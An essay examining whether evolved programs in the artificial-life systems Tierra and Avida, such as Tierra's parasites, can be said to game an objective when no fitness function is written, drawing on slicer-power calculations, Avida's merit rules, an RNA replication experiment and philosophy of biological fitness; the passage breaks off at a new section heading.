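# Whether self-replication is an objective that can be gamed in artificial-life worlds without a fitness function

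## Tierra, Avida and the question their exploits raise

Tierra and Avida are computer systems in which small programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for processor time and memory. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, call such programs digital organisms. In Tierra, and in some experiments with Avida, nobody gives the programs a score. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, which inherit most of the code that made their parents fast and eventually fill the memory.

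Some of the successful programs reproduce in ways that no one planned. The best known are Tierra's parasites, which lack copying code of their own and run their neighbours' instead. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an instruction but not its purpose. It is not obvious that the term applies to the parasites, because it is hard to say what the instruction was or who gave it.

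### The 45-instruction parasite

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in 1990. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes it as a simulated computer with a block of memory, the "soup", that holds about 60,000 machine instructions. Each organism occupies a stretch of the soup and has a simulated processor that runs its code. A component called the slicer gives each processor a short turn in sequence, and experimenters can change how long the turns last. Once organisms fill about 80% of the memory, another component, the reaper, starts removing them from the head of a queue. Newborns join at the back, and an organism moves forward when its instructions produce errors, so old and faulty organisms tend to be removed first. The system also flips bits at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, anywhere in the soup, and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500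 instructions copied.

Ray gave each organism exclusive write access to its own block of memory. He did not restrict reading or execution, so a processor that reaches a neighbour's code runs it.

Programs in Tierra do not use numerical addresses. An instruction to jump or to call a routine comes with a short pattern built from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, which stand for 0 and 1. The system searches outward from that spot for the complementary pattern, with every 0 and 1 swapped, and moves the processor to it. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which find their partners by matching shapes. He thought it critical to making a machine language that could evolve, because almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code. The search can continue past the organism's edge, up to a limit that Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions, so the processor can easily land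 in another organism's code.

Every run starts from a single 80-instruction organism called the ancestor. Ray wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it only the ability to copy itself. It finds its beginning and end by searching for the patterns that mark them, 1 1 1 1 and 1 1 1 0, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It allocates a block of memory of that length and calls its copy routine, whose entrance is marked by the pattern 1 1 0 0, to copy its instructions into the block one at a time. The ancestor then executes an instruction that turns the block into an independent organism with its own processor, and begins the next copy. It executes 839 instructions to make the first copy and 813 to make each later one.

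A single flipped bit is enough to disrupt this process. Instruction 42 (Ray counts from zero) is the third element of the pattern at the entrance to the copy routine. If a mutation turns it from 0 to 1, the pattern 1 1 0 0 becomes 1 1 1 0, which is the end marker. An organism born with the mutation searches for its end, finds the altered pattern about halfway along, and calculates its length as 45. It requests a block of 45 and copies only instructions 0 to 44 into it, so the offspring lacks nearly all of the copy routine.

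On its own, the 45-instruction offspring cannot reproduce. Near an ancestor it can. Its code still includes the call to a copy routine. The search for 1 1 0 0 finds no match within the parasite, continues into the neighbour, and sends the parasite's processor to the neighbour's routine. That routine works from three numbers in the registers of whichever processor is running it: the address to copy from, the address to copy to, and the number of instructions to copy. The parasite's processor arrives with the parasite's numbers, so the host's routine copies the parasite and then returns the processor to where it came from. (By Ray's listing of the code, the mutant parent must already have reproduced this way, since the mutation destroyed the only 1 1 0 0 it had.)

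The parasite gains speed. The ancestor's copying loop executes ten instructions for each one it copies, so a program with 35 fewer instructions to copy saves roughly 350 of the ancestor's 813 steps. That is a large advantage where every organism gets the same slice of processor time. The host suffers no direct damage but faces a faster competitor. However, Standish explains in *Tierra's missing neutrality* that parasites displace hosts until there are too few left to support them, and the parasites then reproduce less. Ray saw this happen when he switched mutation off and grew the two together. Parasites out of reach of a copy routine made failed calls, the resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

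Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions of a run, and other forms followed over about a billion instructions. Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite later got past their resistance. Hyper-parasites overwrote two of the three numbers in a parasite's processor, replacing the address to copy from and the length with their own. The processor then copied the hyper-parasite from that point on, and the parasites went extinct. Social organisms of 61 instructions appeared next, which could reproduce only beside others like themselves. They were followed by 27-instruction "cheaters" that sat between them and captured processors passing from one to the next.

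These organisms wrote only where they had permission to write, and Ray had let organisms execute one another's code, so none of them depended on a fault in the simulated computer. They are still exploits if an exploit is a way of reproducing that uses a feature of the world, or of other organisms, in a way the designer did not plan. This definition leaves open whether anything was gamed. Ray reports that he programmed none of the ecological interactions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes that Ray co-wrote, adds that he expected to tinker for perhaps years before anything interesting happened, but that complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

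It is harder to judge how much parasitism itself surprised Ray. In his paper, he also predicts that programs will evolve to exploit the operating system's features, and he lists parasites and hosts among the relationships those features might permit. But he published that passage with his results, after the parasites had already appeared.

### Avida, with and without rewards

Avida is a later system of the same kind and is now the more widely used of the two. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013). Its organisms also copy themselves instruction by instruction, with occasional errors. They live on a grid, where each newborn goes into a nearby or random cell and replaces any organism already there, according to the encyclopedia of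 the International Society for Artificial Life. Most organisms in Avida therefore die because another organism's offspring replaces them.

Adami, Ofria and Brown also added extra processor time for organisms that perform computational tasks. Many Avida experiments use these rewards, and *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes an environment with them as the standard scenario. LaBar and Adami (2016) explain the procedure in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*. An organism reads in random binary numbers, manipulates them and writes out a result. If the result matches the output of a particular logical operation, the organism's offspring start with a different "merit", which governs their share of processor time. The experimenter chooses the factor by which merit changes.

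Avida's task rewards are designed, so an organism that collected one by a trick would clearly be gaming an objective. Any claim about what evolved in Avida therefore requires checking the experiment's settings, and only experiments that reward no tasks are comparable to Tierra on this question.

In *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?*, Wilke used two environments, one that gave no rewards and one that rewarded every logical operation on up to three inputs. Copying efficiency was only a minor component of fitness in the rewarded environment. Wilke placed 5,000 copies of a handwritten ancestor in the unrewarded environment and let them evolve for 14,000 generations with program length fixed. The most abundant organism at the end copied itself roughly twice as fast as the ancestor, and the population had not improved significantly for more than 10,000 generations.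 In *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (1999) produced simple programs by selecting only for rapid replication, and compared them with complex programs that had earned rewards for mathematical operations.

A graph of copying speed over time in Wilke's unrewarded population would be hard to tell from a graph of an optimisation program's progress towards its target. This resemblance probably explains much of why people are tempted to speak of an objective in these worlds.

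Avida also has parasites, but Luis Zaman introduced them on purpose, according to the International Society for Artificial Life. They run inside a host and take a set percentage of its energy, usually 80%. Because a researcher designed this arrangement, the existence of parasites in Avida is not an exploit or a second example of what happened in Tierra.

### Selection with and without a written score

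Most engineering uses of artificial evolution rely on an explicit fitness function, which the experimenter writes to score candidates. The software generates candidates, tests and scores each one, and copies the high scorers with small variations. The candidates do not copy themselves, and Ray points out that the data structures in such simulations contain no mechanism for replication.

A score of this kind can fail to match what its author wanted. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims, in work he published in 1994, tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move over land. He scored each creature by its average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that reached a high speed by falling over, and some of them somersaulted to prolong it. In this case, we can identify both the score and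 what Sims hoped for, and see how they differ.

Tierra has no fitness score. The nearest thing is a count of each organism's errors, which affects its place in the reaper's queue. The count therefore influences which organisms die, but not directly which get copied. An observer can compare organisms' fitness only by counting their offspring afterwards, which has no effect on the run. The International Society for Artificial Life calls this measured property implicit fitness, in contrast to explicit fitness, which the experimenter sets.

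Avida with rewards falls somewhere in between. The experimenter defines the rewards, but the organism must still copy itself, and *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* stresses that users do not define replication rates. The encyclopedia entry lists Avida under implicit fitness. Ofria and Adami describe it more exactly in *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms*, as a population adapting to an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, combined with an extrinsic fitness landscape that the researcher provides. Their description is a better guide to where gaming might occur because it separates what the researcher put into the world from what follows from organisms copying themselves.

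Ray deliberately left a score out of Tierra. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argues that selection by criteria built into the simulator "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms are then not free to invent their own fitness functions. He expected free evolution to produce forms of mutual exploitation that no designer would have thought of. So it is a little odd to say that the parasites got around his specification, since he chose not to write one, partly to see what would evolve without it.

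### Three answers

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Sims's falling creatures clearly fit this definition. There are three competing answers to whether Tierra's parasites do.

One answer is that the parasites game an implicit objective. Rules about processor time, memory and removal can favour fast copying as reliably as a written score would, and people who know the system often write as if they did. Fortuna and colleagues state that the only selective pressure in Tierra was for rapid self-replication, and they call the parasites cheaters. Ray writes of an "implicit fitness function" that would presumably favour organisms able to replicate with less processor time. A defender of this answer has to show that such a tendency amounts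 to an objective even though nobody chose it. It is harder to show how what the parasites achieve differs from what was intended. Sims's creatures had speed without the kind of movement he wanted, but a parasite that leaves more descendants really has reproduced. Perhaps the intended outcome was reproduction using one's own code, but that claim needs evidence that someone intended it. Ray's remarks also suggest that the supposed objective is rather unstable. He says that organisms in Tierra come to adapt to one another as well as to the simulator, so the traits that help an organism replicate depend on which other organisms are present.

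Another answer defines the objective by what the designers intended. Ray stated in print that he wanted Tierra to generate increasing diversity and complexity, in a parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms which he dated to about 600 million years ago. On this reading, growing complexity was the goal and fast copying was a proxy, the quantity that selection acted on. The two seem to have diverged as the programs shrank. Fortuna and colleagues say that the pressure for rapid replication led to shorter and shorter genomes, and the smallest self-copying program that Ray reports had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with 839 steps for the ancestor.

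But a hope for a whole world is less specific than the purpose of a score, and anyone who takes this view has to explain why the definition should be extended to cover it. It is also unclear whether the exploits frustrated that hope. Ray presents parasites, immunity and cheating as evidence that diversification had begun, and if he was right, they were part of what he had hoped for.

The remaining answer is that the parasites game nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe worlds of this type as having no specific target outcome and no explicit fitness function, and if there is no objective, no organism can satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. This is the simplest answer, and there are good reasons to accept it for the 45-instruction parasite, but it is harder to defend than it first appears. A world without a fitness function still has rules that people wrote for a reason. Ray added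 the reaper because self-copying programs would otherwise fill the memory and lock up the system, and he let errors hasten death, so badly flawed programs die sooner. An organism that followed the wording of such a rule while defeating its purpose might be gaming that rule, whatever one concludes about the world as a whole. Defending the claim that nothing is gamed therefore requires examining each rule separately.

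They also need to explain why people who write about these systems so readily use the vocabulary of gaming. The essay *The artificial life lesson*, for instance, treats reward hacking and specification gaming as new names for things that artificial life researchers had been documenting for thirty years. That is fair for experiments with a written score, like Sims's. For Tierra, the answer may depend on the exploit, and may differ between a parasite that runs its neighbour's code and an organism that evades a rule with a known purpose.

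## How to find out what a world selects for

To find out what Tierra selects for, we can read the code that decides which organisms get processor time, which get copied and which die, and work out which organisms each piece of code helps. Any such code is a selection rule, even if it was only meant to stop the computer from locking up. The slicer is the best place to begin, because Ray gave it an adjustable number whose effect on copying speed is easy to calculate.

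### The slicer power

An experimenter can make all the slicer's turns equally long, or can make their length proportional to the organism's size raised to a power, which Ray calls the slicer power. Let L be the number of instructions in an organism's genome, p the slicer power, and T the number of instructions the organism has to execute to make one copy of itself. In each turn it executes a number of instructions proportional to L^p, and it needs T of them per copy. Its copying speed is therefore proportional to

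L^p / T

At p = 0 all turns are the same length and only T matters. At p = 1 doubling an organism's length doubles its turn. Ray calls this setting size neutral, because an instruction's chance of running does not depend on the size of its organism. When p is below 1, the slicer gives small organisms more processor time per instruction than large ones, and when p is above 1, it gives them less.

The ancestor has L = 80 and T = 839. The smallest self-copying program that evolved has L = 22 and T = 146. The small program's speed relative to the ancestor's is (839/146) × (22/80)^p, which is 5.75 at p = 0 and about 1.6 at p = 1. The two programs are equally fast when p = ln(839/146) / ln(80/22), or about 1.35, and the ancestor is faster at any higher p.

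The small program still wins at p = 1.2, where the slicer already favours large organisms, because it has two advantages and the slicer power acts on only one of them. It is 3.64 times shorter than the ancestor. It also executes fewer instructions for each one it copies, an average of 6.6 against the ancestor's 10.5, which is a further factor of 1.58. The two factors multiply to a combined advantage of 5.75. Setting p to 1 cancels the benefit of being short and leaves the factor of 1.58.

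Ray's listings of the two programs show where most of the second advantage comes from. The ancestor's copying loop contains a jump that ends the copying, followed by a pattern of four do-nothing instructions that specifies the jump's destination. The processor skips the jump until the copy is complete, but it runs through the four instructions on every pass. The 22-instruction program has no such pattern. It saves its starting address before it begins to copy and gets back there with a single "return" instruction, so its loop takes six steps instead of the ancestor's ten.

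A size-neutral slicer therefore still selects for something, namely few steps per instruction copied. Ray found a striking case at the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions in which each organism's slice equalled its size. One program had repeated the working steps of its copying loop three times, so that it went through the overhead of looping once for every three instructions copied. Programmers know this technique as unrolling the loop. (The same program also claimed twice the memory it needed, which doubled its slice.)

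The formula also applies to the 45-instruction parasite. Ray does not report its T, but the parasite saves roughly 350 steps, so T is about 489. The table gives both programs' copying speeds as multiples of the ancestor's.

| Slicer power | 22-instruction program | 45-instruction parasite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.75 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 3.01 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

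The parasite's advantage disappears just below p = 1. Parasites could still arise at that setting, but this kind would gain no speed from parasitism. This agrees with Ray's remark that the parasite out-competes the ancestor in an environment that favours small organisms. So the parasite's success depended partly on Ray's choice of p.

### How well the formula predicts

Ray tried slicer settings on both sides of neutral. When he favoured small organisms, small parasites proliferated. When he favoured large ones, genomes usually grew gradually and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run they passed 23,000 with no apparent limit. In both cases, size changed in the direction L^p / T predicts.

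The formula is less useful for his size-neutral runs. Genomes in those runs stayed at eighty-odd instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then grew to between about 400 and 800 within another one or two million. At p = 1 a long genome has a slight edge, because it spreads the steps outside the copying loop over more copied instructions. But a 160-instruction program with the ancestor's loop would be only about 2% faster than the ancestor, and such a small, steady advantage does not explain why genomes stayed short for so long and then suddenly grew.

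Ray also switched off mutation, set the slicer to favour small organisms, and ran a 79-instruction organism against progressively larger ones. It coexisted with organisms of 80 and 81 instructions in a stable cycle. Against size 82 the cycle became chaotic after about four million instructions, but neither side gained an advantage. The smaller organism's advantage became clear only at size 90, and size 93 died out after about six million instructions. The exception was size 89, which needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself and died out in under a million instructions.

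The fate of size 89 supports the formula, since with slices of similar length the number of steps should matter more than the length of the genome. The result for size 82 does not support it, because a speed advantage of a few per cent should compound over the generations until the slower organism disappears, but the slower organism survived. The calculation seems reliable only for large differences in speed.

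### The optimisation runs

Ray wanted an objective way to compare evolution between runs, so he measured efficiency by genome size and steps per copy. He ran Tierra for 500 million instructions at each of eight mutation rates, which differed by factors of two. Copying errors affected every individual in each generation at the highest rate and one in 128 at the lowest.

At the two highest mutation rates, one in one and one in two, the populations were unstable and often died out. Genomes shrank fastest at one in four, and more slowly as the rate fell further. Ray found the greatest diversity of coexisting genome sizes at one in eight and one in sixteen.

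Ray then repeated the run at one in four, changing only the random seed. In every run, the programs shrank to some minimum size and stayed there, however long he let it continue. The smallest minimum was 22 instructions, and other runs stopped at 27 and 30. He concluded that the system can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no easily reached change improves even though a better program exists.

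The selection rules were the same in all these repeats, so a 22-instruction program would have had the same advantage in the run that stopped at 30, but none appeared there. We can therefore tell from the rules which of two existing programs has the advantage, but not which programs will appear.

The change from 80 instructions to 22 was also less inventive than it looks. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, compared the two listings and found that deletions and six mutations are enough to turn the ancestor into the small program, and that three of the mutations are unnecessary. Most of the deleted instructions only marked places in the code. Ray's ancestor has 48 of these and the small program has five. Ray used four instructions for every marker, but a program this short can work with one-instruction markers.

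### What the formula leaves out

L^p / T measures how fast an organism makes copies, but the organism's success also depends on how long it lives, which the reaper affects separately. When the memory first fills up, organisms generally reproduce only once before they die, so a few places in the reaper's queue could matter a good deal. The 22-instruction program has its instruction for splitting off an offspring near the start of its code. The instruction fails the first time it runs because the program hasn't made an offspring yet, and the error can move the program one place closer to removal. The program's speed evidently outweighs this disadvantage, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it would.

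The formula also treats T as a fixed property of a program, but T can depend on the program's neighbours. The parasite's T is about 489 next to an ancestor, but the parasite cannot copy itself alone. Neighbours can also alter the competition between other organisms. Ray ran a community of twenty sizes of host for 30 million instructions, and only the eight smallest sizes remained, much as the formula predicts. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, the parasite and fifteen host sizes remained, seven more host sizes than without it.

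The third omission is mutation. A fast program whose offspring are mostly defective may lose to a slower one whose offspring mostly work. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001) demonstrated this in Avida. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations, identical except that one in each pair had four times the other's mutation rate. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did it less harm.

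Mutation can also favour short genomes for reasons other than copying time. Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, evolved Avida populations for 200,000 generations at several per-instruction mutation rates and found smaller genomes at higher rates. In a further experiment, they swapped the lowest and highest rates after 100,000 generations, and the long genomes began to shrink while the short ones began to grow. They attribute this to longer genomes having more places where a harmful mutation can occur. The researcher sets the mutation rate in such experiments, so it belongs on the list of selection rules even though it doesn't give any organism processor time.

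### Merit and gestation time in Avida

The corresponding calculation for Avida is simpler, because its developers have written it down. The lab book for Avida-ED, a version of Avida made for teaching, defines fitness as an organism's energy acquisition rate divided by its offspring cost. These are new names for older quantities. According to Devosoft's *General writing tips*, a guide for people who write papers about Avida, the energy acquisition rate is what researchers used to call merit. The offspring cost, formerly gestation time, is the number of processor cycles an organism needs to produce an offspring. If M is merit and G is gestation time, fitness is

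M / G

G corresponds to T in Tierra, and M corresponds to L^p. If the experimenter rewards no tasks and gives every organism the same merit, M is constant and selection favours a low G, just as it favours a low T in Tierra when p = 0.

A task bonus changes M. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organism needs 400 cycles to copy itself and that extra code for performing a logical operation takes another 40. If the experimenter sets a bonus that doubles merit, fitness rises from M/400 to 2M/440, a gain of 82%. Without a bonus, the same code lowers fitness to M/440, a loss of 9%. In general, a task that takes c cycles and multiplies merit by b raises fitness when b is greater than 1 + c/G. With b = 2, the task raises fitness as long as it takes fewer cycles than copying.

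This trade-off is older than Avida. Ofria and Wilke, in *Avida*, recount that in 1992 Adami tried to get Tierra's organisms to evolve the ability to solve mathematical problems, such as adding two numbers. He planned to reward a correct answer with extra processor cycles. If the bonus exceeded the cycles used for the addition, the organism could use the rest to copy itself. Adami succeeded with some simple tasks.

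Experimenters set these rewards in a configuration file. Kenyon College's course page *The Fitness Landscape* tells students that they can control the selective environment by editing this file. Avida can also have less conspicuous selection rules. In the experiments reported in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, an organism died if it executed 2,000 instructions without completing a copy. An organism that needed 2,001 therefore left no offspring, however high its merit, and M / G does not account for this limit.

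In other respects M / G is probably a better guide to survival than the Tierra formula. Newborns in those experiments replaced organisms at random, so apart from the 2,000-instruction limit, death did not favour one program over another, as it does with Tierra's reaper. M / G still leaves out mutation, as the experiment with the 12 pairs showed. The Avida-ED lab book calls its "fitness" a fitness proxy, more precisely a measure of reproductive rate.

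### The phrase "implicit fitness function"

Several researchers say that worlds like these have an implicit fitness function, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Ray uses the phrase "implicit fitness function" in two ways in his main paper on Tierra. In the introduction, he expects freely evolving organisms to produce "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". In the summary, he describes a single function that follows from the physical environment of processor time and memory, and presumably favours copying with less processor time. L^p / T is an attempt to write down this single function. It could not be a formula for the functions that organisms produce, because those change whenever a new type of neighbour appears. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, Ray (1995) repeats the plural version and also calls self-replication evolution's "ultimate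 imperative", which is a stronger claim because an imperative sounds like an objective.

Channon and Damper use the phrase "implicit fitness function" more narrowly. Their paper *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* applies it to the conservation of energy in PolyWorld, Yaeger's simulated world in which organisms controlled by neural networks move about, eat, fight and mate. In a 2000 paper, they say that their own world, Geb, has no obvious counterpart to this energy that might dominate selection. On this usage, an implicit fitness function is a quantity that the designer built into the world and that largely determines which organisms succeed, so not every evolving world has one.

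In *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, Bedau and Seymour (1995) describe survival and reproduction in their model as an implicit function of how well agents find resources and of their internal metabolism. This is probably the clearest way to put it. The world's rules make success depend on certain traits, and nobody has to write that dependence down as a score.

Much of this builds on a distinction Norman Packard made in 1989, which Channon and Damper quote. In extrinsic adaptation, "evolution is governed by a specified fitness function", while intrinsic adaptation happens automatically through the dynamics of many interacting subsystems. Channon and Damper rename these artificial and natural selection. They define artificial selection as imposing something on a system for a purpose outside it, and natural selection as relying only on what goes on within the system.

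They say that Tierra's removal of old and error-prone programs imposes "a degree of artificial selection", but that this is one part of the system and does not prevent natural selection. They also discuss a world by Sannier and Goodman (1987) in which individuals gain strength by eating. The program copies individuals above one threshold of strength and kills those below another. Food grew in two separate areas with opposite seasons. Some individuals evolved into farmers that stayed in one area, and others into nomads that circled the world and arrived at each area in its summer. Sannier and Goodman set the thresholds, but the thresholds did not specify either behavior.

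If the reaper counts as artificial selection, the slicer power should too, since an experimenter sets it from outside and it can reverse which of two programs copies itself faster. But the slicer power is hard to place in Packard's original contrast. It is not just a result of organisms interacting, because someone specified it, and it is not a fitness function, because it doesn't score organisms or copy them.

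### Designed pressure without a fitness function

Both systems have designed selection pressures even though neither has a fitness function, and this gap in the vocabulary makes that easy to miss. Ray wrote no score for Tierra, but he knew he could make selection favour small or large programs by changing one number, the slicer power. His software stored this number with each new genotype it saved, along with the limit on how far an organism could search for a matching pattern, because both affect selection for size.

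Avida users can make a stronger form of the same mistake by assuming that they apply no selection because the system has no explicit fitness function. According to Devosoft's guide, authors should make clear that Avida has no such function, because its organisms copy themselves. This is correct, and users do not set replication rates, but they choose which logical operations earn extra processor time. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, an early paper on the system, Adami and Brown describe "breeding" cells with simple computational abilities. Like an animal breeder, an Avida user applies selection without setting how many offspring each organism has.

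A designed pressure also does not prove that the designer wanted whatever it favours. Adami rewarded addition to get organisms that could add, so his rule does reveal a purpose. But Ray set his slicer to favour small programs in some runs, large ones in others, and neither in his longest runs, to see what would evolve under each setting. Nobody could tell from the setting alone whether he hoped for a particular size, or which one.

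## Whether reproductive success can be an objective

We can't tell from Ray's slicer settings what he wanted, but under all of them the winning programs, short or long, are those that leave the most descendants. So if Tierra's parasites game an implicit objective, the obvious candidate is reproduction. To game that objective, though, an organism must be able to meet it literally while defeating its purpose, as Sims's creatures did with speed by falling over.

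### Organisms as maximisers

Ray writes as if evolution had a goal. He calls self-replication an "ultimate imperative" and an "ultimate goal", and adds that the mechanisms serving it can grow so convoluted that the drive behind them seems superfluous. But a biologist can write this way without believing that evolution aims at anything, so the wording is only weak evidence that self-replication is an objective.

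Ecologists use a more careful version of this idea, which Birch describes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. To study behaviour, they assume that an organism acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, then ask which of the available strategies would be rational. Birch follows the biologist Alan Grafen in calling this the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy. The analogy does not require the organism to reason. It is supposed to work because selection tends to produce populations whose members have roughly the best strategies available to them.

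Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project tries to prove this connection mathematically. It links the mathematics of optimal choice to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a heritable quantity changes from one generation to the next:

Δp̄ = [Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)] / w̄

Here p is the quantity in each organism, w is the organism's number of offspring, Δp is the offspring's value minus the parent's, and a bar marks an average. Suppose four of ten organisms have an unrolled copying loop and leave three offspring each, the other six leave one each, and all the copies are perfect. Let p be 1 for an organism with the unrolled loop and 0 otherwise. The covariance is then 0.48 and the average number of offspring is 1.8. The unrolled loop's share rises by 0.48/1.8, or about 0.27, from 40% of the parents to 67% of the offspring.

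The equation holds for any heritable trait, and offspring number always appears in it. This gives some support to the idea that evolution is about reproduction. But it also makes it odd to call reproduction the objective of Tierra in particular, because Ray could not have built a world with heredity and selection in which another quantity replaced offspring number.

### An experiment that demanded only multiplication

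Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) did choose reproduction as the demand in a well-known experiment on RNA, *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They asked what would happen to the molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply", and they had to do so as fast as possible.

The researchers used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and the enzyme that copies it. Inside a bacterium, this RNA also has to carry the instructions for the virus's protein coat and for parts of the enzyme. In the test tube, they supplied the enzyme ready-made, so a molecule needed only the sequences that allow the enzyme to recognise and copy it.

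They mixed a little RNA with the enzyme and raw materials, kept the mixture at 35°C for 20 minutes, and used 0.02 ml of it to start a fresh 0.25 ml reaction. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the reactions in stages to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes to keep up the pressure for speed. Every reaction used enzyme from the same preparation, so only the RNA could evolve.

After the fourth transfer, the reactions no longer produced infectious RNA. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83% of their original length. Once copying was under way, the final RNA incorporated raw material 2.6 times as fast as the original, and because each molecule was only 17% as long, the number of new molecules grew about 15 times as fast. Their shorter length accounts for a factor of about 5.9, which is only part of the gain, as with Tierra's 22-instruction program. Mills and colleagues suggest that the molecules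 had also come to interact more efficiently with the enzyme.

The researchers wanted to see what fast multiplication alone would lead to, so it was not a loophole that the descendants of a virus's genome lost nearly everything that made it viral. If the researchers had wanted more virus and had used fast multiplication as a proxy, this would be a very clear example of a proxy failing to serve its purpose. They also considered the result unsurprising, since a shorter chain takes less time to complete, and they proposed using the shortened molecules to interfere with the virus's replication.

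Reproduction can therefore be an objective, in the sense that someone can require it and set up a selection rule to enforce it. The shortened RNA did not game that objective, because it did what the researchers asked. A molecule that clung to the pipette and travelled from tube to tube without multiplying would have gamed the transfer rule, satisfying it while defeating its purpose.

### Fitness as reproductive success

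The trouble with the idea of gaming reproduction resembles an old complaint about Darwin's theory, that "survival of the fittest" seems to be an empty phrase if the fittest are simply the organisms that survive and reproduce. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". If that is what fitness means, fitter organisms leave more offspring by definition, and saying so explains nothing. Ray answers that organisms become fit through innovations in their engineering, but he concedes that in some sense life may be "a natural tautology".

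Reproduction is hard to game when the number of offspring is both the measure and the purpose, because no organism can then do well on one and badly on the other.

The usual reply to the complaint about Darwin separates fitness from its results. The philosopher Robert Brandon, in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty, in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a disposition to survive and reproduce. An organism can have this disposition without ever reproducing, just as a vase can be fragile without ever breaking. If one of two identical organisms in Tierra loses its copying loop to a random bit flip before it can reproduce, the two were still equally fit and differed only in luck. A fitter organism can therefore leave fewer offspring than a less fit one, so the theory makes a claim that could be false.

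The original version of this proposal measured the propensity by the expected number of offspring. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a recent defence of the propensity view, gives the example of a wildebeest with a 0.3 chance of no offspring, 0.2 of one, 0.3 of two and 0.2 of three, so its fitness is 1.4.

An organism's fitness can differ from the number of offspring it actually leaves, but the organism could not exploit that difference. An organism of low fitness may leave many offspring by luck. Its descendants inherit its low propensity to reproduce and not its luck, so nothing we could call a trick spreads.

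The gap between immediate offspring and later descendants is more promising. A bird that hatches too many chicks may lose them all to hunger, when the same food would have kept a smaller brood alive. It scores well if we count chicks but badly if we count grandchildren. Fluctuations in growth also affect the number of later descendants. A population that doubles every generation grows from one to 1,024 in ten generations. A population that alternately triples and stays the same size reaches only 243, although its growth factor also averages two.

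Brandon responded to such cases by subtracting a term for variance from the expected number of offspring, but he left the form of the term open because it depends on the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone could complete the formula, since each strategy for reproducing provokes counter-strategies among competitors. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* rejects the correction. Where populations grow by repeated multiplication, the right average is the geometric mean, which for three and one is the square root of three, or about 1.73. By this measure the fluctuating population is less fit, so no separate penalty for variance is needed.

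Whoever is right about the formula, a researcher who ranks organisms by their immediate output can misjudge which will prevail. This could happen in Avida, where fast programs lost to slower but sturdier ones at high mutation rates. The researcher's ranking has no effect on the run, so a fragile program that tops a ranking of copying speed gains nothing from its position, even though it looks as if it has gamed the ranking.

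The researcher also chooses the time span. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defines fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population "for a specified number of generations". Over a few generations, the 45-instruction parasite was fitter than the ancestor where the slicer favoured small programs. Over a period long enough to include the hyper-parasites, the parasites died out. Nobody had specified whether Tierra was supposed to select for short-term or long-term reproduction, though one could say that the parasites had increased the first in a way that reduced the second.

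The charge of gaming would be stronger under a different definition of fitness. We could follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and call an organism fitter if its traits do more to solve the "design problems" that its environment sets. Fitness would then be an engineering standard, and an organism might reproduce without meeting it. Copying one's own code looks like a design problem in Tierra, and the parasite has no means of solving it. But it is hard to say who set that problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that design problems, if taken literally, are all relative to the overarching objective of leaving more descendants, which the parasite achieved using few resources.

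### What counts as reproducing

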